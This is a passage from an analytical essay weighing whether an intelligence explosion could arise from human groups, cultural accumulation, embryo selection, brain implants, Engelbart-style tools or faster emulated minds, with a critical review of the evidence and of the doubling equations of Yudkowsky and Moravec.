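Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can choose the size of the group. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports that Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They concluded that larger groups lost less knowledge and improved their tools more often. Andersson and Read reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that larger groups did worse. The result therefore probably depends heavily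 on how researchers score success.

Two other experiments varied how many earlier attempts each learner could see. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, gave jigsaw puzzles to 80 people. Performance improved over the rounds when people could see three half-finished puzzles from the previous round, but not when they could see only one. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports the opposite result with paper planes. Planes flew further over the rounds when each learner saw one earlier design, but not when they saw two or four, possibly because the extra designs overloaded people's memory. A jigsaw player can copy a correct corner from one puzzle and an edge from another, but part of one plane design is little use in a different design. Larger groups may therefore help most when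 people's contributions are easy to combine.

*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports the experiment that bears most directly on the dispute, because it varied both individual ability and group structure. The experiment compared how well people and simple learning programs built virtual objects. Human reasoning made an important difference to how much people invented. But groups built more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time, and they did best when they were large and their members were only partly connected.

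Tasmania is the best-known case of a small population apparently losing technology, and Henrich devised the 2004 formula to explain it. Tasmanians did lose bone tools, but a recent archaeological review cited in the paper-plane study found that they went on to make other, more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* recounts that critics also question the model's assumptions and point to small populations elsewhere that kept very complex technology. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that a small population causes technology to decline overall.

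This makes it hard to predict how much a group would gain from more members, though it casts little doubt on the broader point that human technology accumulates in groups.

### Civilisation as the thing that improves itself

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length and answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

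Chollet argues that a brain can do little without a body, an upbringing and a culture. Someone with great potential born 10,000 years ago would have learned a language of perhaps 5,000 words and never seen writing. Even today, people with exceptionally high IQs do not achieve exceptional power over the world. He concludes that the main limit on a person's intelligence is their environment, and that most human problem-solving ability lies in books, computers, mathematics and institutions, which have long been improving themselves. In his view, civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, but a single such AI could not build its own successor, just as a single person could not build a superhuman AI.

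Vinding (2020), in *When Machines Improve Machines*, makes a similar argument about the economy. People have always built new tools with the best existing tools, and computers already do calculations in the design process that no human could. In an example Vinding takes from the software engineer Ramez Naam, Intel's engineers design new chips on computers that run on Intel's existing chips. This is the same kind of feedback loop that people expect from self-improving AI, but Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger. Vinding adds that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, hardware and energy would soon limit their progress, so an intelligence explosion would depend on whether the whole economy could grow explosively.

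This is good evidence that feedback alone does not produce runaway growth. It supports the human-thought view less than it first appears to, because Chollet and Vinding use the self-improving civilisation as a reason to doubt any kind of explosion. Chollet describes progress as roughly linear. Yudkowsky correctly replies that world economic output has grown exponentially, but Bloom and colleagues found that steady percentage growth in the industries they studied required more and more researchers.

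Yudkowsky's better reply is to the claim that brains are not the bottleneck. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had no extra laboratories, progress might speed up fifty times instead of a thousand, because they would still have to wait for some experiments. The figure is only an illustration, but it would be surprising if progress did not speed up at all. Even if tools and institutions hold most of a civilisation's knowledge, the people who use them can still limit how fast that knowledge grows.

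The MIRI reply also uses two games to argue that one mind can beat many. In the first, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who had coordinated their moves in an online forum with the help of four chess masters. People share their thoughts through speech and writing, which are slow, so a thousand brains aren't equivalent to one brain a thousand times as large. But one game against a crowd of mostly weaker players, who chose moves by voting, is weak evidence about well-organised groups.

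The second case is stronger. Human players built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it after three days of playing against itself. This refutes any general rule that a single system cannot outdo a civilisation's accumulated effort. But Go has exact rules that determine who won, so the program could generate all the experience it needed. A system designing drugs or computer chips has to get much of its experience from the physical world.

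### Past leaps as new social units

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, three researchers in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, give a more optimistic version of the argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They reject the picture of a single enormous mind improving itself. They say that each earlier "intelligence explosion" produced a new social unit of thought rather than an upgrade to individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language allowed knowledge to build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate work that no member fully understood. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy.

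Evans and colleagues see AI as the next step in their series. Language models learn from the written record of human social life, and people already work with them in mixed teams. An agent with a hard problem can make copies of itself, give each a different part, and combine the results. Evans and colleagues expect billions of people to interact with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents, and they think the intelligence explosion has in a sense begun. They want developers to work as hard on institutions for agents, with defined roles like judge and jury, as on the agents themselves.

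The series fits writing and law well, since neither required a new kind of brain, but it fits the earliest step badly. The evidence linking primate intelligence to group size is a correlation between group size and *brain* size, so individual brains were changing too. According to Muthukrishna and Henrich, human brains tripled in size over the last few million years and are now about 3.5 times as large as a chimpanzee's. They argue that brains grew mainly because larger ones could learn more from other people. If so, larger brains and richer cultures caused each other, and history does not show that social changes alone increased intelligence.

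Extending the argument from people to AI agents also makes it compatible with either view. Trillions of agents that think roughly as well as people would fit the human-thought view's claim about ability. But a theory of social units doesn't require its members to stay at that level, and a society of much more capable agents would fit the new-minds view.

### A society inside one model

Evans and colleagues' main evidence from AI is a study that two of them co-wrote, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). It examined reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including close relatives of both.

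Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted signs of conversation in the written reasoning: questions that the text then answers, shifts to a different approach, conflicts between views, and attempts to reconcile them. After adjusting for length, questions with answers were 34.5 percentage points more likely to appear in R1's reasoning than in the reasoning of its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, and shifts of approach were 21 points more likely. The differences between QwQ-32B and its own counterpart were even larger. R1 also produced more of these patterns on harder problems.

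Kim and colleagues next asked Gemini how many distinct voices each text contained, and what their personalities and expertise were. For one chemistry problem, it identified five voices, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. To check its reliability, they gave it 1,196 real debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true number (0.86).

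That test doesn't settle whether R1's reasoning contains several voices. Every debate had between two and eight speakers, so the test could not measure how often Gemini identifies several voices in one person's thoughts. The definitions also count "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives and trying a new approach as a shift, but somebody working alone on a hard problem does both.

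The researchers also intervened on models in two kinds of experiment. In the first, they took an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 and found an internal signal that is active when text expresses surprise or realisation, as with "Oh!" in conversation. They amplified or suppressed this signal while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. In the second, they trained two 3-billion-parameter models on worked solutions, written as either a dialogue or a monologue, and then rewarded each model for correct answers and proper formatting.

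| Experiment | Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the surprise signal | Suppressed | 23.8% |
| | Unchanged | 27.1% |
| | Amplified | 54.8% |
| Training Qwen-2.5-3B, after 40 steps | Monologue examples | about 28% |
| | Dialogue examples | about 38% |
| Training Llama-3.2-3B, after 150 steps | Monologue examples | about 18% |
| | Dialogue examples | about 40% |

The training results are the better evidence that conversation helps, since both versions covered the same problems and had correct answers. A Qwen model that started without examples also became more conversational as it learned, although the researchers rewarded only accuracy and format. It eventually caught up with the model that had started from dialogues, so for Qwen the dialogue examples mainly sped up learning.

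The surprise signal is harder to interpret. Amplifying it made the model check its results much more often, which would help a lone reasoner too. Amplifying randomly chosen conversational signals raised accuracy only about 4 percentage points more than amplifying random non-conversational ones. Most of the large gain therefore seems to come from something specific to surprise, such as noticing a mistake, rather than from conversation in general.

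*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes the same model's reasoning without treating it as a society. It divides the reasoning into defining the problem, working out a first answer, reconsidering it one or more times, and giving a final answer. R1's correct chains of thought also tend to be shorter than its incorrect ones, so more internal debate is not always better. In *Import AI 444* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts the findings on conversation but reads them as a sign of one model's growing ability to represent other minds.

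Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. Evans and colleagues make the stronger claim that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard tasks. The interventions don't establish that, because the researchers ran them on much smaller models than R1, mostly with arithmetic puzzles. R1 is also a single model. Even if it reasons like a committee, training improved the ability of one mind, which is what matters on the new-minds view.

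### Teams of AI agents

Teams of separate agents are a fairer test, because researchers can compare a team with one of its members. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team on four sets of tasks, using similar amounts of computing. On financial analysis, which agents can divide up and do in parallel, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Agents in teams had to use some of their computing to communicate, and errors spread between them.

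Teams also helped less, or even did harm, once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks alone. If that pattern holds for newer models, individual ability partly replaces teamwork as agents improve. The models tested date from 2025, and today's agents are far better at long tasks, so the threshold has probably moved.

Evans and colleagues could fairly answer that agents, like people, need institutions, and that better-defined roles might reduce communication overhead and stop errors from spreading. But even the team with a coordinator did worse on the planning task, so adding a leader is not enough by itself.

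### Why groups of apes build no civilisation

The main objection to this argument is that chimpanzees also live in groups, use tools and learn from one another, but have no civilisation. A larger or better-connected population of chimpanzees would presumably not develop physics. On this view, individual ability limits what a group can accumulate, and more capable individuals could accumulate things that no human group can. Yudkowsky uses the comparison to test Chollet's arguments. Chimpanzees also depend on their environment, but humans still became far more capable than they are.

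Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, replies that the comparison attributes the effects of culture to the brain. Early humans probably had about the same potential to learn language and mathematics as people do now, yet for most of their history they had no science. The enormous gap between humans and chimpanzees today grew gradually, as people taught one another and improved their tools. As individuals, humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in their ability to learn language, their strong tendency to learn from others and their willingness to cooperate, and chimpanzees have better working memory.

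Vinding also argues that nobody can repeat this leap, because our ancestors already went from having no abstract explanations to having physics and biology, and from having no cumulative technology to having a great deal of it. On this view, a more capable mind could still refine human theories and machines.

Vinding uses chess to question the idea that human ability occupies a narrow band far below what is possible. A beginner's rating is about 300, Magnus Carlsen's peaked at 2,882, and the rating for perfect play is estimated at around 3,600. Carlsen is therefore much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But chess is a small, closed game in which perfect play sets a definite limit, and we have no reason to expect the same proportions in engineering or science.

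The claim about unrepeatable steps has a similar weakness. Humanity can discover physics for the first time only once, but other steps of comparable size may remain, and we might not be able to name them in advance.

Collective-brain researchers accept part of the objection. Muthukrishna and Henrich list conditions under which a species can start to accumulate culture, including faithful copying and "smart ancestors" who were already good at learning by themselves. Both depend partly on individual brains. The most natural reading is that individual ability had to pass a threshold before culture could build up, and that groups then produced most of the later progress with roughly the same brains. That explains why chimpanzees have no civilisation and why humans went so long without science.

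Henrich's formula suggests that individual ability still matters above the threshold, because people who copy more accurately can sustain harder skills in a smaller group. AI may change this without being any cleverer than people. Yudkowsky points out that every newborn human has to learn from scratch, whereas software can copy its knowledge. Perfect copying makes α zero in the formula, so even a tiny group would keep all its skills and add to them, provided that β, the variation between learners, stays above zero. A million identical agents that all try the same thing would have very little variation.

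## Enhancing human brains

If individual ability limits what a group can accumulate, people could try to raise that ability in themselves. This is one of Vinge's four routes, and it would not require anyone to build a mind from scratch. People might choose embryos with favourable genes, connect brains to computers, or think with better tools. For this to bring about a Singularity, enhanced people would also have to find the next enhancement sooner than ordinary people would have.

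### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer one or more of the embryos to the womb. Parents who want a more intelligent child could have the embryos' DNA read and pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated how much this could raise IQ in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which MIRI had announced as a preprint in *New Paper* (2013).

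The calculation starts with how much siblings differ in the genes that affect IQ. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so their variance is 225. If genetic differences whose effects add up account for half of this, the genetic variance is 112.5. Among children of the same parents, it is about half as large, or 56.25. The square root gives a standard deviation of 7.5 points, the figure Shulman and Bostrom use.

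On a bell curve, the best of 10 random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. Multiplying these figures by the standard deviation of 7.5 points gives the expected gain over an embryo picked at random. The last column repeats the calculation with a standard deviation of 4.65 points, roughly what one company's predictor can detect.

| Embryos | Best embryo, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain if prediction were perfect | Gain with a 2026 predictor |
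|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 7.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 11.7 points |

Selecting the best of 100 embryos instead of the best of 10 adds only about 7 IQ points, even with perfect prediction, and an IVF cycle usually produces far fewer than 100.

According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, launched its embryo service in June 2025 and in September 2026 presented models that analyse about 7 million genetic variants. Among ten embryos, the gap between the highest and lowest predictions is 14.3 IQ points. The expected gain over an average embryo is half that, 7.2 points. A reader commenting at Aporia, an online magazine, got about 7 points for the best of ten from a calculator published by Herasight, another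 company.

Better predictors would help, but not enormously. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (Gwern) estimated from data available in 2016–17 that the genetic variants then in use could explain at least 33% of the variation in intelligence scores, and that selecting among ten embryos could gain at most 9 points. Nucleus's model explains about 19% of the variation. The gain rises with the square root of the share explained, so going from 19% to 33% would increase the gain by only about a third.

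Predictors also tend to be less accurate within families. Researchers build them by comparing unrelated people, whose genes partly reflect how they grew up, because parents who pass on genes linked to education often also provide a home full of books. That information doesn't help in choosing between embryos with the same parents. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (Selzam et al., 2019) found that predictions of cognitive traits were on average 60% stronger between families than within them. A loss of that size would reduce a promised 7.2 points to 4.5. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings, so its figures should already include the loss. However, the siblings were all of European ancestry, and such predictors usually work less well for other groups.

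Nobody has yet measured the intelligence of children selected this way. The National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, found that Nucleus had not shown it could identify the embryo that would have the highest IQ as an adult, according to Radar Digital. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine holds that clinics should not yet offer this kind of screening, because the evidence that it is safe and effective is too weak. Nucleus was still offering predictions of intelligence in December 2026, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*.

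Even if the 7.2 points are real, one round of selection would make very capable people more common rather than create minds more capable than any human's. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If every child gained 7.2 points and the spread stayed the same, the proportion would be about one in 170.

A passage quoted in a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical safe drug that improves everyone's thinking by 1%. Nobody would notice the difference in one person, but across the world's 10 million scientists it would be equivalent to adding about 100,000 scientists. This comparison assumes that a gain in ability is interchangeable with a gain in numbers, which is probably fair for small gains. Enhancement on this scale therefore fits the human-thought view at least as well as the new-minds view.

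Larger gains need repeated selection. Shulman and Bostrom discuss making eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, which would let scientists run several generations in a laboratory before any child was born. Researchers have bred mice from eggs made from stem cells. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that, if the method worked in humans, five rounds of picking one embryo in ten would add less than 65 IQ points, and ten rounds less than 130. Someone 130 points above average would be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, and would count as the new kind of mind that the new-minds view requires. But these figures are upper limits, and they assume that the effects of genes keep adding up in combinations that nobody has ever had.

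### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface records electrical activity in the brain, and software translates it into commands for a machine. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink, Musk's implant company, had worked with more than 30 participants by November 2026. American regulators had just approved its first pivotal trial, the kind companies use to seek permission to sell a device. The implant remains experimental. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active trials in which people with paralysis control a computer or a robotic arm, and others in which people with severe speech impairment produce words by thinking them.

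Brain implants have produced impressive results for people who have lost the use of their hands or voice. *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (Moran, 2026) describes users communicating at home "at speeds approaching natural conversation". *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) reported a speed of 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first user had reached 8 bits a second when moving a cursor, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Its staff reached about 10 with a mouse.

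These rates measure how quickly a person can get a decision out of the brain. The implant does the job of a hand or a mouth, so a perfect one would let a paralysed user communicate as fast as everyone else, but it would not help the user work out what to say. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister estimated that human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, conveys only about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion. If that is right, the slow step is inside the brain, and a faster connection in or out would not speed it up.

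Sending signals into the brain is harder than reading them, and Neuralink plans to try it in people with severe vision impairment, after implanting a visual prosthesis in a blind cat. This too would restore an ability that most people already have. An implant that improved thinking would have to take part in it, for example by holding more information than human working memory can, or by doing some of the reasoning and returning the result in a form that neurons could use. None of the listed trials tests such an implant. Looking up a fact through an implant instead of a phone would save a few seconds, but the person would still have to understand the answer.

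Musk has larger hopes for the technology. According to *The Merge*, Vance's profile of Neuralink's first patient, Musk thinks humans and machines will become one. If such a merger produced something much smarter than a person, it would be hard to say whether the result was an enhanced human brain or an AI attached to one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, counts any mind with non-biological parts in its cognitive system as artificial, so by his definition a sufficiently intelligent person with an implant would be an AI.

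### Engelbart's tools for improving tools

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, hoped to make people more capable without altering their brains. His 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* proposed to improve how well people understand complex problems and find solutions. In a passage quoted in Nielsen's slides (2015), Engelbart says he means a way of life rather than "isolated clever tricks", one in which hunches and trial and error exist alongside powerful concepts, better notation and electronic aids.

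Engelbart treated a person and their language, tools, methods and training as one system. *H-LAM/T*, a University of British Columbia blog page named after his abbreviation for it, notes that he had built an early version of such a system for himself out of edge-notched index cards. Computers offered much more, because software engineers could use better software to write even better software. His team built a working hypertext system and, in 1968, showed 1,000 computer professionals a mouse, video conferencing, email and linked documents in a single demonstration.

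Forty years later, Hanson used Engelbart as a test case in a debate with Yudkowsky about whether a small group could get far ahead of the rest of the world. In *Engelbart As UberTool?*, a post at Overcoming Bias, he compared Engelbart's project with UberTool, an imaginary company that improves a set of tools, uses them to improve them again, and continues until it can more or less take over the world. Engelbart had seen earlier than almost anyone what computers could do, had many of the details right, and led a skilled team for years. Hanson called this a "perfect storm" for such a takeoff and asked what odds it would have been reasonable to give one. Engelbart never suggested that his team could go that far, and it did not. The case is therefore a reason to doubt that a takeoff will follow whenever tools help to make better tools.

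Yudkowsky (2008), in *Engelbart*, replied that the loop was too weak because the tools left the brain unchanged. He supposes that Engelbart expected word processing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their work was struggling with the typewriter. The real improvement would be 2%. Most of the work of writing is finding good sentences and good arguments, which the brain does through processes that people can't observe or adjust. Inventing better computers depends on the same hidden work, so better tools would help people only slightly in inventing still better ones.

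Hanson had asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of the 1950s, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how much further improvement each gain leads to, not the size of the first gain. A compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, can process its own source code and become 50% faster, but only once, because the faster version produces the same instructions as the slow one. In another of his examples, a team's productivity rises by 50%, which leads to a further 10% gain and then a further 1%. The process then stops, leaving the team about two-thirds more productive than at the start. In terms of Yudkowsky's fission analogy, each improvement triggers far less than one more of similar size.

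He added that Engelbart's team produced only a tiny share of the technology it used. Other companies made its chips and generated its electricity. If a team creates 1% of the progress it depends on, making that team 50% more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5%.

This last argument is strong against UberTool but weak against the human-thought view, which is about society as a whole, so the gains of the companies that made Engelbart's chips count too. Yudkowsky grants that the mouse did take over the world, in a "broad slow cascade" that became part of ordinary economic growth. A commenter at Overcoming Bias called all of modern computing the UberTool, on much the same grounds as Vinding's Intel example, but that loop has not caused runaway growth.

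The argument about hidden work does apply to society as a whole. The factor of ten is only a supposition, but better editing software plausibly does little for the quality of ideas. The objection would not apply to a tool that did the hidden work itself, but the machine would then be doing much of the thinking, so the improvement would no longer be in the person's mind.

The computer scientist Alan Kay also gave a less theoretical explanation for why Engelbart's programme stalled, saying that Engelbart was trying to make a violin and most people don't want to learn the violin. Macroresilience's *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013) finds this convincing for the mass market, where ease of use matters most and Engelbart dismissed it. Karabeg's *Doug Engelbart's Unfinished Revolution* (2014) reports that Engelbart ended his life feeling that people had put only "3.6%" of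 his vision into practice. If he was right, his programme has been tested less thoroughly than the 2008 debate assumed. Yudkowsky would probably answer that this supports his own view, because Engelbart designed for users like himself and no software could turn other people into Engelbart. Yudkowsky thought that would very probably require rewiring their brains directly.

### Whether the loop can run away

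Enhancing the brain itself answers the objection about hidden work, because an abler researcher might find better ways to enhance the next one. But embryo selection is slow. A selected child needs more than two decades to become a scientist, so there can be only about four rounds in a century. At 7.2 IQ points a round, the total gain would be less than 30 points, or about two standard deviations, even if every parent takes part and the easy gains never run out. As with population growth, the generation time is too long for growth to become singular. Selecting over several generations in a laboratory would make each step larger, but the children would still have to grow up before they could improve the method.

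The philosopher David Pearce, in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), also expects gains passed down through the generations to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which would be a momentous change but not a Singularity. Editing the genes of embryos might speed this up. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) describes embryo editing as tightening the feedback loop between cultural and biological evolution.

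Pearce hopes adults will edit their own genes rather than wait for a new generation. They could add genes, grow new neurons, and use their improved minds and ever better software to plan the next round of edits. He expects this self-improvement to grow exponentially, slowly at first and then explosively.

His own examples show why it might not. Scientists gave mice extra copies of a gene involved in learning. The mice learned better but also seemed to become more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person who wanted the same benefit could make a second edit to dull the pain. Each correction may have its own side effects, and the number of combinations to check grows very quickly. Pearce admits that long-term human trials would take decades and that ethics committees would probably refuse most of them. He expects enthusiasts to experiment on themselves, using software to predict the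 results. But an edit that makes someone cleverer for a year and ill after ten would look like a success at first, and faster thinking would not reveal the harm any sooner. Many genes linked to intelligence probably have much of their effect while the brain is developing, in which case changing them in an adult would achieve less.

Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether a method is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent minds. He points out that ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible in this sense. Genetic engineering might make it so. Enhanced people might then discover enhancements that we could not, so he accepts that an intelligence explosion could begin with them. But biological tissue probably limits how fast a brain can work, and the brain's basic layout may limit what it can do. He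 suspects that any enhancement that keeps a biological core will be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion".

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter argues that in a brain with artificial additions, the artificial part would take over. Suppose an implant starts with 1% of the brain's capacity for useful thought and engineers double its capacity every two years. It would match the brain after a little over 13 years. Ten years later it would have 32 times the brain's capacity, and the biological part would contribute about 3% of the total. The doubling time is made up, and no existing implant contributes to thought, but any steady improvement in the machine would eventually lead to the same result.

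So enhancement could start an intelligence explosion, but the later stages would probably depend on machines unless someone found a way to redesign living brains as quickly as engineers redesign computers. Nobody has proposed a convincing way to do that.

### Enhancement as the safer route

Some people favour enhancement because it is slower. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for halting the development of superintelligent AI. They suggest making people smarter as one way forward, since much smarter people might work out how to build such an AI safely. Yudkowsky defended the possibility of an AI explosion against Hanson in 2008, and now recommends the weaker feedback loop because it is less likely to run away. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, compared methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification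 methods* (2024) and regards genetic changes to future children as the most promising.

Enhancement is arguably safer than AI because an enhanced person would start with a human brain and human emotions and would grow up among other people, while an AI's motives come from a training process that its developers only partly understand. Enhancement would also arrive in small steps, giving society time to notice problems.

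But human motives are not always reassuring. Pearce, who also prefers the biological route, points out that people killed over 100 million others in the twentieth century, and he thinks leaving human nature as it is poses the greatest danger. He would change people's motives along with their intelligence, which gives up some of the safety of familiar motives. Unequal access is another worry. D'Agostino notes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford.

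The bigger difficulty is that this route depends on AI developers waiting for it. A child born in 2027 from an embryo chosen in 2026 will turn 25 in 2052. Enhancing adults could be quicker, but no existing method would make a healthy adult far more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore pair the proposal with a call to halt AI development.

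## Running human-level minds faster

An enhanced person would still take two decades to grow up and would still think at the speed of neurons. A human-level mind running on a computer would have neither limit. It could start work as soon as someone copied it onto a machine, and it would think faster whenever engineers built a faster one. This is the purest argument for a Singularity without new kinds of minds, because the minds become faster but no cleverer.

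### The doubling argument

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an early version of the argument that human-level machines could speed up progress in computing, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once human-level machines matched the human computer scientists in total capacity, the cost would halve in two years. Cheaper computing would then buy more machine scientists, who would cut the cost faster still. Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the whole field, would cost $100 million in 2025. If people then spent a further $10 million a year, his equations would reach infinity about 11 years later. He took this as a sign that the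 equations would fail near that date, but thought the research community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold before then.

Solomonoff's machines become more numerous, not faster. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to speed in a 1996 essay, which Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes:

1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. Researchers produce each doubling, so speed really doubles every two years *of work*.
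3. If human-level AI does the research, speed doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them.
4. Each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast. The first takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on.

The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After ten doublings, the researchers think 1,024 times as fast as at the start and have done 20 subjective years of work, with about a day and a half of the four calendar years left. They never experience any acceleration, because every doubling takes them two subjective years.

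Yudkowsky later abandoned this argument. Chalmers notes that the essay is now labelled "obsolete", and that Yudkowsky does not endorse its reasoning from hardware trends or its forecast of a Singularity by 2021 in his later work. But in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) used a similar scenario to illustrate what makes a feedback loop strong. He imagined the whole economy, chip engineers included, running as brain emulations on the chips it produces.

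One way to measure the loop is by how much faster engineers work with better chips. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's human engineers had computers from ten years in the future, they would need perhaps 17 months for the next doubling instead of 18. A commenter objected that nobody could design modern chips without modern computers to simulate them, and Yudkowsky replied that clusters of older machines would be enough. Emulated engineers who received chips six doublings ahead would do everything 64 times as fast. The loop is therefore much stronger when engineers run on computers than when they only use them, which is a problem for any version of the human-thought view that relies on biological people with better tools.

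Even long delays hardly matter in this scenario. If engineers running at a thousand times normal speed got stuck on chip design for ten subjective years, less than four days would pass in the outside world. Yudkowsky still called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". He expected someone to try making the emulations more intelligent, which would reintroduce new kinds of minds. He also thought that an explosion of merely faster minds left out the difficult and interesting part of the problem.

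### How much faster each generation must be

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) asked how much the argument depends on doubling. He first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computing speed, as when one discovery halves the work a program has to do and another doubles the number of circuits on a chip. He judged this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. So he tried weaker assumptions, in which computers create knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. Knowledge then grows only exponentially if that power is proportional to knowledge, but becomes infinite in a finite time if the power is proportional to the square of knowledge.

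Growth only slightly faster than exponential can reach infinity in a finite time. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, considers a quantity that grows at a rate equal to its own size raised to some power. It reaches infinity at time 1 if the power is 2, and at time 100 if the power is 1.01. If the power is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the quantity never reaches infinity.

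The same boundary appears in the doubling argument. The table shows how many months each generation of machines takes to produce the next, assuming the first takes two years and the time needed falls in proportion to the machines' speed.

| Generation | Each twice as fast as the last | Generation *n* is *n*² times as fast as the first | Generation *n* is *n* times as fast as the first |
|---|---|---|---|
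| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| Total for all generations | 48 | 39.5 | no limit |

The total of the last column grows slowly, passing ten years at the 83rd generation and twenty years only after more than 12,000 generations, but it has no upper limit, so there is no singularity. Moravec's weaker condition requires speed to rise only slightly faster than in that column, and the squared speeds in the column before it more than meet this condition.

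A common objection to such equations is that research gets harder. In the mailing-list post *Re: Hans Moravec*, Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns diminish and ever more computers and people are harder to coordinate. If thought only gets faster, and each doubling of speed takes twice as much thought as the one before, the extra speed exactly cancels the extra work. Each doubling then takes two calendar years, as in ordinary exponential growth. If the thought required grows by a fixed factor of less than two, the total time for all the doublings is still finite.

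The research behind Moore's law grew much more slowly than that. Bloom and colleagues found an eighteenfold increase since the early 1970s. Spread over twenty-odd doublings, that is about 12% to 14% more research for each doubling than for the one before. At that rate, the four years in Yudkowsky's argument would become a little over four and a half, so diminishing returns of the size measured for chips do not defeat the argument by themselves. However, this calculation assumes that a tenfold increase in speed is equal to ten times as many researchers, and that designing a chip consists entirely of thinking.

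### When loops cannot get any shorter

Differential equations like Moravec's treat progress as continuous, but AI systems and chips improve in steps. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up sound from a speaker 30 metres away. The volume rises in jumps a tenth of a second apart, because the sound needs that long to travel back. Steps in AI development can take months or years, and this makes infinite growth much harder to achieve:

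1. A quantity that grows in steps can reach infinity by a given date only if one step adds an infinite amount or infinitely many steps fit in before that date.
2. No single step adds an infinite amount, so infinitely many have to fit.
3. They fit only if their lengths have a finite sum, as two years, one year, six months and so on do.
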